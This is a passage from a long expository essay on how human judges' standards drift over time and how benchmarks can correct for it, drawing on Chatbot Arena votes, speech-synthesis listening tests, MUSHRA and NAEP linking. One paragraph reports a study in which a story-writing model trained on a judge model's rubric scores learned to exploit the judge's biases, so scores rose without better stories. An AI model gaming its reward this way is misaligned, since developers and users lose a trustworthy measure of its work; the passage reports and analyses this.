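So far, these results fit pure level drift. To look for order change, Chen and colleagues measured how often votes that picked a winner went to the stronger model, the one with the higher Bradley–Terry rating over the whole period. Between January and August 2024, the trend in this share was 0.00 points a month, and the data rule out a total change of more than about 2 points in either direction. Meanwhile, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, replacing votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same.

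The first months look different, because the stronger model's share fell during 2023. At one stage it was 9.4 points below its starting level in May, and from December onward it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Voters may have become less attentive, the stronger models may have got worse, or people may have begun to value something else in an answer. Few people were voting then, and on a small set of models, so chance may also explain part of the fall. Still, the evidence for a stable ranking covers less than eight months.

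A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of the votes in each of two pairs, and later wins 75% in one pair and 45% in the other. The average is still 60%, but voters in the second pair now prefer the other model. A shift in taste from long answers to short ones could produce these results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Only separate results for each pair could show whether it occurred.

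Arena's votes also concern general chat, where a wrong fact or broken code can decide a vote. One of the log's tags marks prompts that call for creativity, but Chen and colleagues used it only as a control. Judgements of correctness should be harder to reverse than judgements of style, so a stable ranking of chatbots is weak evidence for a stable ranking of short stories. Shoppers and pop listeners did change their preferences. The log ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether voters kept getting harsher at the same pace.

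### Old voices, new listeners

Speech synthesis has a longer record of repeated judgements. Researchers usually evaluate a synthetic voice by its mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating from listeners who hear recordings one at a time and rate each from 1 to 5. Since 2005, an annual competition called the Blizzard Challenge has compared systems that read text aloud, and a later series has compared systems that convert one speaker's voice into another's. Both publish their recordings and ratings, so anyone can ask new listeners to rate the same recordings.

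*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) combined recordings from nine of these competitions, held between 2008 and 2020, with samples from a modern speech toolkit. There were 187 systems, counting natural human speech, and each of 304 listeners rated one recording from every system.

Cooper and Yamagishi compared the systems' new scores with their original ones for each competition. The correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, so the systems that had done well originally did well again. The scores still changed, and the typical change, measured as the root mean square of the differences, ranged from 0.09 points for the toolkit's systems to 0.77 for the 2018 voice conversion competition.

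This measure gives the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't show whether listeners had become harsher. The pattern doesn't look like steady drift either, because the oldest scores should then have changed most. The typical change was 0.33 points for the 2008 competition and 0.77 for the 2018 one. A more likely cause is that listeners now judged each system alongside 186 others, many of them much better or much worse than those in its original competition. The new listeners were also native speakers of Japanese judging English speech, and Cooper and Yamagishi had lowered the sound quality of some recordings to make it the same for all of them.

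Ratings of individual recordings were less stable than ratings of systems. The correlation between old and new ratings of single recordings was as low as 0.55 for one competition, because each recording had only a few listeners and their differences did not average out. Re-rating a handful of individual stories in a benchmark is likely to produce similar noise.

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, one for each of the older technologies, and had listeners rate them together with four modern neural systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. They kept their order, but the gap between two of them was no longer statistically significant.

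The older systems were judged again nine years later, alongside newer and better ones. Either the delay or the new comparison could explain the lost point. Listeners might have grown used to better voices in daily life, or they might have heard better voices a minute earlier.

### How the other items in a test move a score

*Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) measures how a system's ratings depend on the other systems in the test. Range-equalizing bias is listeners' tendency to use the whole rating scale whatever the quality of the recordings they hear. Cooper and Yamagishi reused their 187 systems in four new tests, one with the best 93 and the others with the best 46, 23 and 11. Two hundred native English speakers took part, and each heard only one of the four selections.

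In the original test, no recording from the best 11 systems received a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The weakest of the 11, an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, fell by 1.28 points, from about 4.1 to about 2.8. In each of the other three tests, the largest fall was around a point. The best systems' scores hardly changed, and a few rose slightly.

Some of these falls may reflect the change from Japanese speakers to English speakers as listeners, since Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full test with the English speakers. Comparisons among the four new tests are safer because they all used the same kind of listener. The 2011 entry lost 0.89 points when judged among 23 systems and 1.28 when judged among 11, so narrowing the selection seems to have lowered its score by about 0.4 points.

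Narrowing the range also made small differences easier to hear. Among the best 11 systems, only 2 pairs differed significantly in the original test, but 25 did when listeners heard those systems alone. The systems' rankings also differed a good deal between the two tests, with a rank correlation of just 0.31, but this probably isn't a real change in order. Both pairs that differed significantly in the original test kept their order, and only systems that the original test couldn't reliably separate changed places.

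A wide range can thus hide real differences at the top. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, Bailly, André and colleagues describe a similar limit of the method itself. Listeners who rate isolated sentences no longer distinguish the best synthetic speech from human recordings, although closer comparisons of the same sentences still reveal weaknesses in the synthetic speech.

As the technology improves, researchers unintentionally narrow the range of quality in their tests, because they compare new systems only with other good ones. Cooper and Yamagishi illustrate this with Tacotron 2, a well-known system that scored 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. The three studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the fall can't be attributed to any one cause, but it shows how misleading a table of published scores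 would be. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) advise researchers not to compare scores across papers, and to include any rival system in their own listening test instead.

The ranking of systems is more stable than their scores, but it too can depend on how researchers run a test. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) varied details such as how they recruited and instructed listeners, and got at least three different rankings of the same three well-known systems. If a benchmark switches to a new pool of judges, its ranking could therefore change, and researchers could mistake this for a change in taste.

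### Adaptation level and range-frequency

Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, explains how verdicts can change while the work stays the same. In this theory, people judge a thing against a reference that combines their experiences of similar things. As the things they encounter improve, the reference rises and the same thing seems worse. The reference moves slowly because each new experience is only one of many. If someone has read 100 answers with an average quality of 5 and then reads one of quality 8, a simple average rises only to 5.03.

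Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory of 1965 concerns the category a person chooses, such as a 3 or a 4. The choice depends on where an item lies between the worst and best items the person has in mind, and on how many of those items it beats. In symbols, the judgement of an item of quality $s$ is

$$J = w\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} + (1-w)\,F$$

where $F$ is the share of the other items that rank below it and $w$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to the range. On a five-point scale the rating is then $1 + 4J$. Suppose that four voices are evenly spaced in quality, so that both parts of the formula give the same answer. The table shows the predicted ratings in the original test, in one without the worst voice, and in one with two better voices at the same spacing.

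| Voice | Original four | Worst removed | Two better voices added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1.0 | not in test | 1.0 |
| Third | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Second | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Best | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Removing the worst voice lowers the next-worst voice's rating the most, leaves the best voice's rating unchanged and widens the gaps between ratings. All three effects appeared in Cooper and Yamagishi's narrower tests. Adding better voices lowers the ratings of most of the old ones and brings them closer together, which fits the one-point drop and the loss of a significant difference in the study by Le Maguer and colleagues. A simple version of adaptation-level theory, in which a rating depends only on an item's distance from the reference, fits these results less well because it predicts that every voice's rating will fall by the same amount and the gaps will stay the same.

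If listeners compared voices only with others in the same test, range-frequency theory would predict that the weakest voice always averages 1. The 2011 entry still scored about 2.8, so listeners evidently also compare voices with worse ones they remember from outside the test.

On Arena, adaptation-level theory fits the main results. It predicts that regular voters should become harsher as they meet better models, and that newcomers should arrive already harsh if they have used good models elsewhere. But a voter who ranked each answer among all the AI answers they could remember would behave the same way, so Arena's votes can't distinguish between the two theories. In both theories, a person perceives a single quality for each item and always rates the better item higher. If the order changes and judges come to prefer a different story, what they count as quality must have changed, and neither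 theory explains how that happens.

### Separating slow change from immediate context

A score can fall because judges have changed over the years or because of what else they have just seen. To separate the two, researchers need to vary one while holding the other constant.

Context alone can change scores, even when the date of judging stays the same. After their 2022 study, Le Maguer and colleagues ran four experiments on the 2013 systems. According to a summary from their research centre, ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, the presence of both better and worse systems affected the scores. Much of the one-point drop in the old voices' scores could therefore be due to the new systems rated alongside them.

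In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues at Google repeated 113 listening tests that the company had run between September 2021 and September 2022. The repeats took place in October and November 2022 and used the same recordings, question and scale. Some tests asked for ratings and others for a choice between two recordings. In each rating test, people heard only one system, so other systems could not affect its score. On average, the ratings changed by 0.015 points, with a margin of error of 0.021, so there was no sign of drift.

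Individual scores still moved up or down by about 0.07 points, nearly three times what the usual formula for statistical error would predict. That formula treats every rating as independent, but one listener may supply many of them. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, add that individual raters behave differently over time, which makes both ratings and choices less repeatable. A small change between two rounds of a benchmark may therefore be noise even when the published margins of error suggest otherwise.

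Camp and colleagues found that direct choices between two systems were more repeatable than separate ratings of each. Results of side-by-side tests had a correlation of 0.975 with those of their repeats, compared with 0.835 when the researchers subtracted one system's rating from the other's.

Voters on Arena judge each answer alongside one other, so comparing votes on the same pair keeps that immediate context constant. Chen and colleagues also checked whether a strong model in a voter's previous battle made the next verdict harsher, and found that it didn't. When they compared verdicts from the same voter, those that followed a strong model were, if anything, slightly milder. A longer run of strong models might have had more effect, as in a listening test with dozens of good voices. But newcomers' first votes, which followed no earlier battle, also became harsher, so most of the drift on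 Arena was probably a slow change in the voters.

Arena's voters became harsher within months, while Google's listeners did not. One possible reason is that the speech tests were often repeated well under a year later, perhaps after only a few weeks in some cases. The questions also differed. Listeners rated how natural a voice sounded, and the standard for that is a human voice, which doesn't improve. Arena's voters had to decide whether an answer was good enough, and the best available answer got better every few months. If the different questions explain the results, judges should drift less when a benchmark's question refers to a fixed standard, though it is hard to think of an equivalent of the human voice for fiction or graphic design.

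Context is the more immediate danger for a benchmark that adds new entries each year and has people rate everything together. Older works will lose points as soon as better ones join them, even if the judges' standards haven't changed.

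## Holding the scale still with fixed references

Harsher judges and stronger competition both lower the scores of works that haven't changed. A benchmark's makers can measure this by keeping some works, called frozen references, in the test permanently and having people judge them again in every period. If the references' scores fall, the judges or the competition must have changed, and the makers can correct every other score by the same amount. Chen and colleagues call this re-anchoring and tested it on Chatbot Arena. Audio engineers and testing agencies have used related methods for decades.

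### Estimating and subtracting the shift

Re-anchoring takes four steps:

1. Choose several references and save the exact works.
2. In every period, mix the references in with the new entries, unlabelled, so that the same judges see both under the same conditions.
3. Average the references' scores in each period. The change since the first period is the shared shift.
4. Subtract the shared shift from every other score.

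In symbols, if $y_{it}$ is the score of work $i$ in period $t$ and $\bar y_{Rt}$ is the references' average, the work's score by the first period's standard is

$$\tilde y_{it} = y_{it} - (\bar y_{Rt} - \bar y_{R0})$$

Suppose voters reject 18% of a writing assistant's answers in one year and 26% two years later, while rejections of the fixed references rise from 15% to 22%. Harsher judging then accounts for 7 of the assistant's 8 extra points. The remaining point comes from a change in the assistant itself, perhaps because its makers updated it. The assistant's current-standard score is a 26% rejection rate, and its fixed-standard score, which uses the first year's standard, is 19%.

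That last point may be noise. If each of the four percentages comes from 2,000 votes, the standard error of the result is about 1.8 points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 26,000 votes for each percentage.

This result also depends on how harshness affects rejection rates. Subtraction assumes that harshness adds the same number of percentage points to every rate. If it instead multiplies the odds of rejection, the references' odds rose by a factor of 1.6. Multiplying the assistant's original odds by 1.6 gives a rejection rate of 26.0%, so harshness would explain the whole increase.

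Judging references of different quality can help show which assumption fits better. When Chen and colleagues divided Arena's pairs of unchanged models into thirds by strength, rejections rose by 1.63 points a month for the weakest third, 1.76 for the middle and 1.75 for the strongest. If the odds had been multiplied, rejections would have risen about 1.3 times as fast for the weakest pairs as for the strongest, so subtraction fits these data better. But subtraction can give impossible rates when rejections are rare. For a pair with a 15% rejection rate in August 2024, subtracting Arena's 17.8-point rise since May 2023 gives −2.8%.

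### The test on Chatbot Arena

Chen and colleagues tested re-anchoring on the 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. They treated each model in turn as the product and the other unchanged models as the references. For each calendar month, they estimated how far rejections had shifted in pairs that didn't include the model. They then subtracted this shift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend. The test was out of sample in that a model's own votes weren't used to estimate its correction.

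Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Anyone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 were getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month.

Some of that improvement comes from the arithmetic. Even if the 18 models had drifted at very different rates, subtracting the others' average from each would have left some rises and some falls, which would largely cancel out. The results for individual models are better evidence. No significant trend remained for 14 of the 18, but three kept a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction did not fully work for those four. Their hosts may have changed how they ran the models, or voters may have changed their minds about something particular to those models' answers.

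The size of the correction also depends on which models serve as references. Rejections rose by 1.41 points a month in pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, but by 2.12 points in pairs of models with published weights. The two groups were on the site in partly different months, which may explain the difference. Still, using the second group to correct the first would subtract 0.7 points too much each month, so after a year, models that had not changed would seem to have improved by more than 8 points.

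Arena's references were models, which kept answering new prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference because they also hold the task fixed. Saving them is easy for a benchmark of stories or images, where the reference is a file. But people still have to judge the references in every period, because the shift in standards in one month can't be used to infer the shift in the next.

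### References at both ends of the scale

Adding the same number of points to every score is not enough if some scores move more than others. In the earlier range-frequency example, adding two better voices to a listening test of four lowered the best original voice's score from 5.0 to 3.4 but left the worst at 1.0. If the makers used only the worst voice as a reference, they would see no change, but if they used only the best, they would add 1.6 points to every score.

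With both voices as references, they can fit a straight line that converts new scores into old ones:

$$\text{old score} = a + b \times \text{new score}$$

The line has to convert 3.4 to 5.0 and leave 1.0 unchanged, so $b = 4.0/2.4 \approx 1.67$ and $a \approx -0.67$. The second-best voice, which now scores 2.6, converts to about 3.7, its original score. References should therefore cover the range of quality that the benchmark measures. Using more than two helps, because a line can always be drawn through two points, so checking whether it fits takes at least a third.

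Audio engineers place references at both ends of the scale within a single test. They use a method called MUSHRA ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, sets out its rules in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). The method is intended for systems that noticeably degrade sound, such as those that compress it heavily for streaming.

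Each listener hears an original recording of about ten seconds, labelled as the reference. They also hear up to 12 unlabelled versions of it, most of which come from the systems being tested. One is a hidden copy of the original, and two are anchors, which are copies that the engineers have deliberately degraded. The low anchor loses all sound above about 3.5 kHz and the middle anchor all sound above 7 kHz, so both sound duller. The listener can switch freely between versions and rates each one from 0 to 100.

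The hidden copy of the original recording fixes the top of the scale. Listeners are instructed to give at least one version 100, because one of them is the original. The ITU excludes anyone who rates the hidden copy below 90 for more than 15% of the recordings. In every test, a score of 100 therefore means that the listener judged a version to be as good as the original.

The anchors fix the lower part of the scale more loosely. They give listeners examples of poor sound, so a decent system is less likely to score badly just because it is the weakest in the test, as happened to the 2011 Blizzard voice. But the low anchor has no prescribed score, and the instructions say that the worst version need not fall in the "bad" category. ITU also excludes listeners who rate the middle anchor above 90 for more than 15% of the recordings. It makes an exception for any recording where more than a quarter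 of the listeners rated that anchor above 90, because the filtering may not have damaged the recording much.

Scores between the two ends can still shift, because anchors steady the range part of the range-frequency formula but not the share of other versions that a system beats. Suppose the two parts count equally and a system's quality is halfway between the ends. It will score 50 if it beats half of the other versions, but 35 if it beats only a fifth of them. ITU acknowledges that listeners compare a system with the other versions as well as with the reference, and it warns against using additional anchors to rescale results between tests. So although ADAPT recommends MUSHRA as more robust than the mean opinion score, MUSHRA's middle scores are not safe to compare across years.

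Creative work also has no equivalent of the original recording, which a perfect audio system would reproduce exactly. ITU has a separate method, BS.2132, for tests where rating faithfulness to a reference makes no sense. To keep taste out of the test, MUSHRA's rules call for recordings that are neither so attractive nor so disagreeable that they distract listeners from flaws in the sound. A fiction benchmark could still include a weak story and a strong one as hidden anchors, but readers would decide their scores, and those scores could drift.

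### Common questions in educational tests

Testing agencies also need some items that stay the same. They use them to measure changes in the students, whereas a benchmark's makers use them to remove the effect of changes in the judges from their scores.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes how NAEP staff published about half of the questions from the first mathematics assessment, in 1972–73. They kept the rest confidential and used them again in 1977–78. Using shared questions like these to put scores from different tests on one scale is called linking.

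Suppose students average 62% on one test and students five years later average 57% on another. If both groups average 60% on the questions that appeared in both tests, the students are probably equally able and the new questions are harder than the ones they replaced. Without the common questions, the later students would seem less able.

NAEP later adopted item response theory, which gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. The simplest version uses the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance of a correct answer, as if the student were playing against the question. As with Bradley–Terry ratings, the scale has no fixed zero, so NAEP has to use the questions shared between years to put their results on the same scale.

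This works only if the common questions keep the same difficulty relative to one another. In 1994, three of the 195 reading questions in NAEP's long-term series seemed to work differently than before, so the staff treated them as new. A benchmark's makers can likewise stop using a reference whose score moves very differently from the others. But if many references move this way, taste has probably changed, and removing them would hide the change.

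### The reading anomaly of 1986

NAEP's reading scores fell sharply from 1984 to 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the investigation had delayed the 1986 results by at least four months. Those results were apparently the first abnormal ones in NAEP's 18-year history.

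Most members of an expert panel blamed the declines on changes in how NAEP had designed and run the test. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued that the declines were real. Chall may have been partly right. A later analysis, which Education Week (1990) summarised, concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and recovered by 1988.

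But the same analysis attributed the anomaly mostly to asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Haertel explains that many questions had moved to other places in the test booklets, and that the questions around them may have affected students' answers. Zwick (1992) also attributes the apparent fall partly to changes in order and context. The later analysis's lesson from the 1986 reading results was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP never reported those results.

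More than the wording of a question therefore had to stay the same. The equivalent mistake in a benchmark would be to keep a reference story's text unchanged but move it from the start of a session to the end, when readers are tired. The later analysis also recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Benchmark designers could give new references a similar trial period.

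When a procedure has to change, NAEP runs a bridge study, in which comparable groups of students take the old and new versions at the same time, so any difference beyond chance must come from the procedure. Its staff did this in 2004, when they revised the long-term assessment. Among other changes, they dropped the tape recordings that had paced students through the questions and removed "I don't know" as an answer. The results of the two versions differed by only a few points.

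A bridge study could also have helped explain the jump in Netflix ratings in early 2004. If Netflix had kept the old rating labels for a random group of customers for a few months, comparing their ratings with those of other customers would have shown whether the new labels caused the rise.

### Two assessments, and two scores

A test that never changes gradually stops matching what schools teach. NAEP dealt with this by running two assessments in parallel, starting in 1984 for reading and 1986 for mathematics. The long-term trend assessment kept the old content and, until 2004, most of the old procedures. Its results can be compared with those from the early 1970s. Main NAEP changed with the curriculum, and by 1992 it had changed so much that both subjects had new scales and new trend lines.

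The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the government agency responsible for NAEP, explains in *About the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* that the long-term trend assessment measures progress over a long period, while main NAEP measures students against current curricula and standards. NCES warns that the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.

The content of the stable assessment has become outdated. When Haertel wrote, its reading content still followed objectives from 1979–80, and its mathematics content followed those from 1981–82. NAEP's first objectives, published in 1970, had included slide-rule calculations for 17-year-olds and the use of library card catalogues. NAEP's governing board left science out of the long-term assessment from 2004 because much of the content was seriously out of date. A long record of how well students answer obsolete questions is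 accurate, but it is of little use for judging how well they understand science now.

*NAEP Trends*, a comparison of the two series published by the American Institutes for Research, found highly similar results for 1990 to 2009, with clear differences only in elementary and middle school mathematics. The choice between a fixed standard and an updated one therefore mattered fairly little over those two decades. It could matter a lot more for fiction or design if readers and clients change what they value faster than schools change what they teach.

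Chen and colleagues recommend that sites such as Arena also report a fixed-standard score and a current-standard score. For the writing assistant, these would be rejection rates of 19% and 26%. An engineer checking whether an update damaged the assistant needs the 19% figure, and a manager checking whether customers are satisfied needs the 26% figure.

On Arena, the two scores would have differed greatly. Voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles in August 2024, slightly more than in May 2023. Subtracting the 17.8-point rise for unchanged pairs gives a rate of about 3% by the May 2023 standard. That figure is very rough, because subtraction is unreliable near zero, but it suggests that the models had improved greatly by the old standard even though voters were no more satisfied.

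Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters which answer in each pair is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. An Arena voter who chooses "both are bad" does not record a preference. With two questions, that voter would still help to rank the models, and the site could track the share of acceptable answers separately from the ranking.

### Comparing exam scripts across years

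An exam board that publishes every paper after the exam can't use common questions to link one year to another. It can instead link the students' answers by comparative judgement. Examiners read pairs of scripts, one from each year, and decide which is better. The Bradley–Terry model then places the scripts from both years on one scale.

Suppose last year's pass mark was 60, and last year's scripts with that mark have a strength of 0.4 on this scale. If this year's scripts with the same strength received 55 marks, this year's paper was probably harder, and a pass mark of 55 would require work of the same quality. Examiners comparing two scripts don't have to remember last year's standard, and a harsh examiner is equally harsh to both. But they have to decide whether a good answer to an easy question is better than a fair answer to a hard one. They may also recognise which script is older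 from the topics it covers, and favour one year.

A fiction benchmark could use the same method by asking today's readers to choose between saved stories from 2024 and new ones. Because the readers would be comparing stories with each other, level drift would not affect the result.

However, the result would show which stories are better by today's taste. If readers have tired of a style that was popular in 2024, the older stories will lose partly because they are out of fashion. Readers in 2024 might have preferred them, but a comparison made now can't show whether they would have.

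### References that age, become famous or leak

A reference becomes useless once nearly everyone gives it the same verdict. If 97% of voters reject it, its rejection rate can rise by only 3 points, however harsh they become. The ITU gives similar advice for MUSHRA, where scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80. As AI systems improve, even a reference that was impressive when the benchmark began may reach the bottom of the scale, and the benchmark's makers would then have to add better ones.

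References may also disappear for practical reasons. None of the unchanged models on Arena in May 2023 was still there in August 2024. The last of them, gpt-4-0314, had its final recorded battle in June. Saved stories last longer than hosted models because storing them costs almost nothing.

Famous works make poor references too. Many readers would now recognise "A Machine-Shaped Hand", the AI story that the *Guardian* published, and some would judge its maker or its reputation. Keeping references secret prevents this, but then outsiders can't check whether the references were chosen sensibly.

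NAEP compromised by publishing some questions after each assessment and never reusing them. Each published question ended one series of comparisons, and by the early 1980s the shortage of the earliest questions was one of the main reasons for the redesign. A benchmark needs a large initial supply of references if its developers plan to publish them gradually.

Reference stories can leak into training data, a problem that school tests did not have. If developers train a model on a reference story, the model may learn to imitate it. Readers will then meet its phrases more often, and the story may start to seem clichéd even though its text hasn't changed. Suppose its score falls by 1.5 points, while comparable stories that didn't leak fall by 1.0. Anyone who corrects for the drop by adding 1.5 points to every new entry's score will overrate them all by half a point. A leak can also affect a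 judge model if its training data include the references and their scores.

Makers can check for leaks by splitting the references into two sets and showing one much less often or to fewer people. If the more exposed set's scores fall faster, the extra drop probably comes from exposure, so they should use the other set to estimate the shift.

### Errors along a chain of links

When references have to be replaced, judges need to score the old and new ones together at least once. The old references link the earlier periods to that session, and the new ones link it to later periods. If references are replaced every year, comparing scores ten years apart depends on a chain of ten links.

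Each link has some sampling error. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the standard error of the whole chain is the square root of the sum of the squares. For ten links with a standard error of 1 point each, this is

$$\sqrt{10 \times 1^2} \approx 3.2$$

A single link would then have a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, and the whole chain about 6, so a real change of 5 points over the decade could easily go unnoticed.

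Errors that always point in the same direction add up faster. If leaks make each year's references fall by half a point more than other works, the chain will be wrong by 5 points after ten years, and collecting more votes will not reduce this error. It's therefore worth keeping a few of the original references for the whole decade, even if judges rarely see them. They link the first year directly to the last, which can reveal an error that has built up along the chain.

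A chain can become uncertain in little more than a year. In Arena's log, no model connects the first month to the last, and the 17.8-point rise between them has a standard error of 2.7 points, or a margin of about 5 points either way, despite more than a million votes. NAEP's staff could not link the first writing assessment, in 1969–70, to the 1984 one at all. They connected the first mathematics assessment to the later scale only by extrapolating from questions it shared with the second.

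### When judges prefer different works

Re-anchoring is designed to correct level drift. When the order changes, it can correct the average of the references without resolving any comparison between old and new taste. In the example below, readers come to like ornate prose less, while their opinion of plain prose stays the same. The benchmark has one reference in each style and is used to measure two other stories, A and B.

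| Work | First year | Later year | Later year, re-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate reference | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Plain reference | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| A (ornate) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| B (plain) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The references' average falls from 3.2 to 2.7, so the makers add 0.5 to every later score. This restores the references' average but not the original order of the stories. A led B by half a point in the first year, but in the later scores B leads A by half a point, both before and after the correction.

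Stretching the scale doesn't help either. A straight line that returns both references to their original scores would slope downward, so a higher score in the later year would convert to a lower score in the first. It would leave A's 3.0 unchanged and convert B's 3.5 to about 2.7. A would again score higher than B, but both stories would score well below what the first readers gave them.

One reference fell by a full point and the other did not fall, which is a warning sign. Makers who look only at the average would miss it, so they should also publish the change in each reference. They should choose references in several styles, too. If both had been plain, neither would have moved, and A's fall would have looked like a fault in A.

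The makers could correct each style separately, by adding 1 point to ornate stories and nothing to plain ones. In this example, that would restore A to 4.0 and leave B at 3.5, as in the first year. But an ornate story and a plain one that today's readers rate equally would receive different scores. The makers would also have to decide how ornate each new story was, and guess what the earlier readers would have thought of styles that did not exist in their time.

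## Freezing a standard in a rubric, an expert panel or a judge model

Frozen references keep the works fixed, but people have to judge them again in every period. A benchmark's makers can instead try to store the standard itself as a written rubric, an expert panel's verdicts, or a judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares works in place of a person. Any of these can go out of date even if nobody changes it.

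### Written rubrics

A rubric lists the criteria for good work and often describes what deserves each score. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes TasteBench, a small pilot by researchers at the company Chance AI. TasteBench tests whether AI models can tell good work from bad in images, branding, books and technical material such as diagrams and code. Experts see two items and decide which is better crafted, more coherent and more appropriate to its brief. They have to ignore popularity and controversy. The rubric has a version number, and any edit creates a new version.

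A rubric's text is easy to preserve, but some of its criteria depend on things outside it. One of TasteBench's criteria for branding is distinctiveness, which depends on what other brands look like. If a hundred companies copy a logo that was distinctive in 2026, the logo will fail that criterion in 2028.

The rubric used in *Beyond Correctness*, the study of creative texts matched for correctness, has the same problem. Annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a 3 required writing as good as professionally published work, so the top score depends on what magazines are publishing. A formulaic text scored 1, and the examples of formulaic writing include a subheading on every paragraph and the word "quantum" outside a scientific context. These look like habits of chatbots at the time. A newer model could drop both and be just as formulaic in some other way, and graders who looked for the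 listed examples would then score its texts too highly.

Example works can preserve some of what a rubric's wording leaves out. The annotators for *Beyond Correctness* had eight hours of training, which included scoring 50 texts that had agreed scores and discussing their disagreements. A later panel could train on the same texts, and comparing its scores with the agreed ones would show whether it read the rubric the same way.

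People also revise their criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift in 2024. Suppose an editor plans to grade 200 stories on plot, style and originality. After 60 stories, she has read a dozen that end with someone looking out of a window, and she starts taking off a point for that ending. Her first 60 scores and her last 140 follow different rules, although the printed rubric is the same. She couldn't have written the new rule in advance, because it came from reading the stories.

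A rubric written before grading will omit things that graders learn from the work, and one written afterwards won't match the early scores. The rubric's makers can draft it on a trial batch of stories, freeze it, and then have graders score a different batch in random order. The graders' criteria may still change, but random order makes the change less likely to favour one model over another. Scoring some of the first stories again at the end would show how much the criteria had changed. If the rubric is later revised under a new version number, the gold labels still follow the old version until experts judge the stories again.

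A rubric becomes less useful much faster if developers train models on it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes training a small model to write stories, using a judge model's scores on a fixed rubric as rewards. The scores rose almost to the maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version did not consistently improve. The paper attributes this to the model learning to exploit the judge's biases. After a few hundred training steps, a high rubric score was a much weaker sign of a better story than it had been at the start.

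The paper's method adds a new criterion every 100 steps, gives it half the weight, and replaces scores with choices between two stories. On the FictionBench benchmark, the resulting model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the model trained on the fixed rubric. On a second writing benchmark, the two models scored 80.9 and 80.3, so the advantage was not general. The figures also don't show how much of the advantage on FictionBench came from changing the rubric, because the switch from scores to choices may also have contributed.

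### Expert panels and their verdicts

Gold labels record a standard as verdicts on particular works, which need no explanation. For TasteBench, three experts compared 250 pairs, and the majority decided each label. Wu and colleagues required at least 60% agreement to exclude unclear cases, but this rule excluded none. Three people choosing between two items always produce a majority of at least two to one, so the rule can exclude a pair only if someone declines to choose.

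Wu and colleagues then looked for ways to score well without any taste, and found two. A program that always chose the first item in each pair would have scored 95.6%, because the experts' preferred item was usually listed first. A program that looked only for telltale words in the filenames would have scored 91.2%. Shuffling each pair and renaming the files would easily fix both faults.

The third fault was that the pairs were too easy. Wu and colleagues tested five AI models on a version with the order shuffled, and all five got every branding, book and technical pair right. Their scores differed only on the 80 image pairs, where they ranged from 83.8% to 91.3%. The experts had also been unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, and they agreed with the makers on all 225 pairs where the makers had recorded which item they meant to be better. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has not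 measured a field if every model gets full marks in it.

Easy pairs probably keep their labels for a long time, because few people at any date would choose the worse item. For the same reason, they contain little information about taste. Close pairs contain more, but their labels depend heavily on who was on the panel. Suppose that 60% of all qualified experts prefer work A to work B. The chance that a majority of three randomly chosen experts prefers A is

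$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$$

Two separate panels of three would therefore give the pair opposite labels about 46% of the time ($2 \times 0.65 \times 0.35$). If 90% of experts preferred A, the panels would disagree only about 5% of the time.

Thus, if a benchmark replaced its three experts after two years, almost half of its closest labels could change even if taste had not. Panels of 25 would reduce this to about 26%. It also helps to have some of the old experts judge the same pairs as the new ones, as in NAEP's bridge studies, to separate the effect of changing experts from a change in norms.

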